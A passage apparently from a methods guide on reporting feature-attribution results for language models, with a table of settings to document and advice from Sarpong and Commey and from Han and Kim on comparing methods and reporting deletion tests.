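| Aggregation | How each vector became one number; whether the sign was kept | Dot product; sign kept |
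| Baseline | The replacement for missing tokens; the number of steps or samples | Zero embeddings; 300 steps |
| Target and foil | The generated token or span; logit, probability or log-probability; how the analyst chose the foil | Logit of "noir" minus logit of "blanc", the most likely other colour |
| Eligible tokens | Which parts of the input could receive credit; which parts stayed fixed | The English sentence; template and generated prefix fixed |
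| Length | The number of units; any truncation, division into passages or adjustment for length; the value of $k$ | Four words; no truncation; $k = 1$ |

Sarpong and Commey recommend that researchers compare these settings before reporting that two methods disagree, and then rerun each method with a larger budget, such as more samples or integration steps. If the scores change, part of the disagreement is approximation error. They consider the disagreement substantive only if the settings match and the scores no longer change.

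A report of a deletion test should state what unit was removed, what replaced it and what quantity was measured. Han and Kim also ask for the output on a fully masked input and the score that an uninformative attribution would get by chance. Results from a single trained model also need caution, because Han and Kim's chance-corrected recovery of the motif for the protein GATA1 ranged from 0.27 to 0.49 across five training runs, although the models were almost equally accurate.
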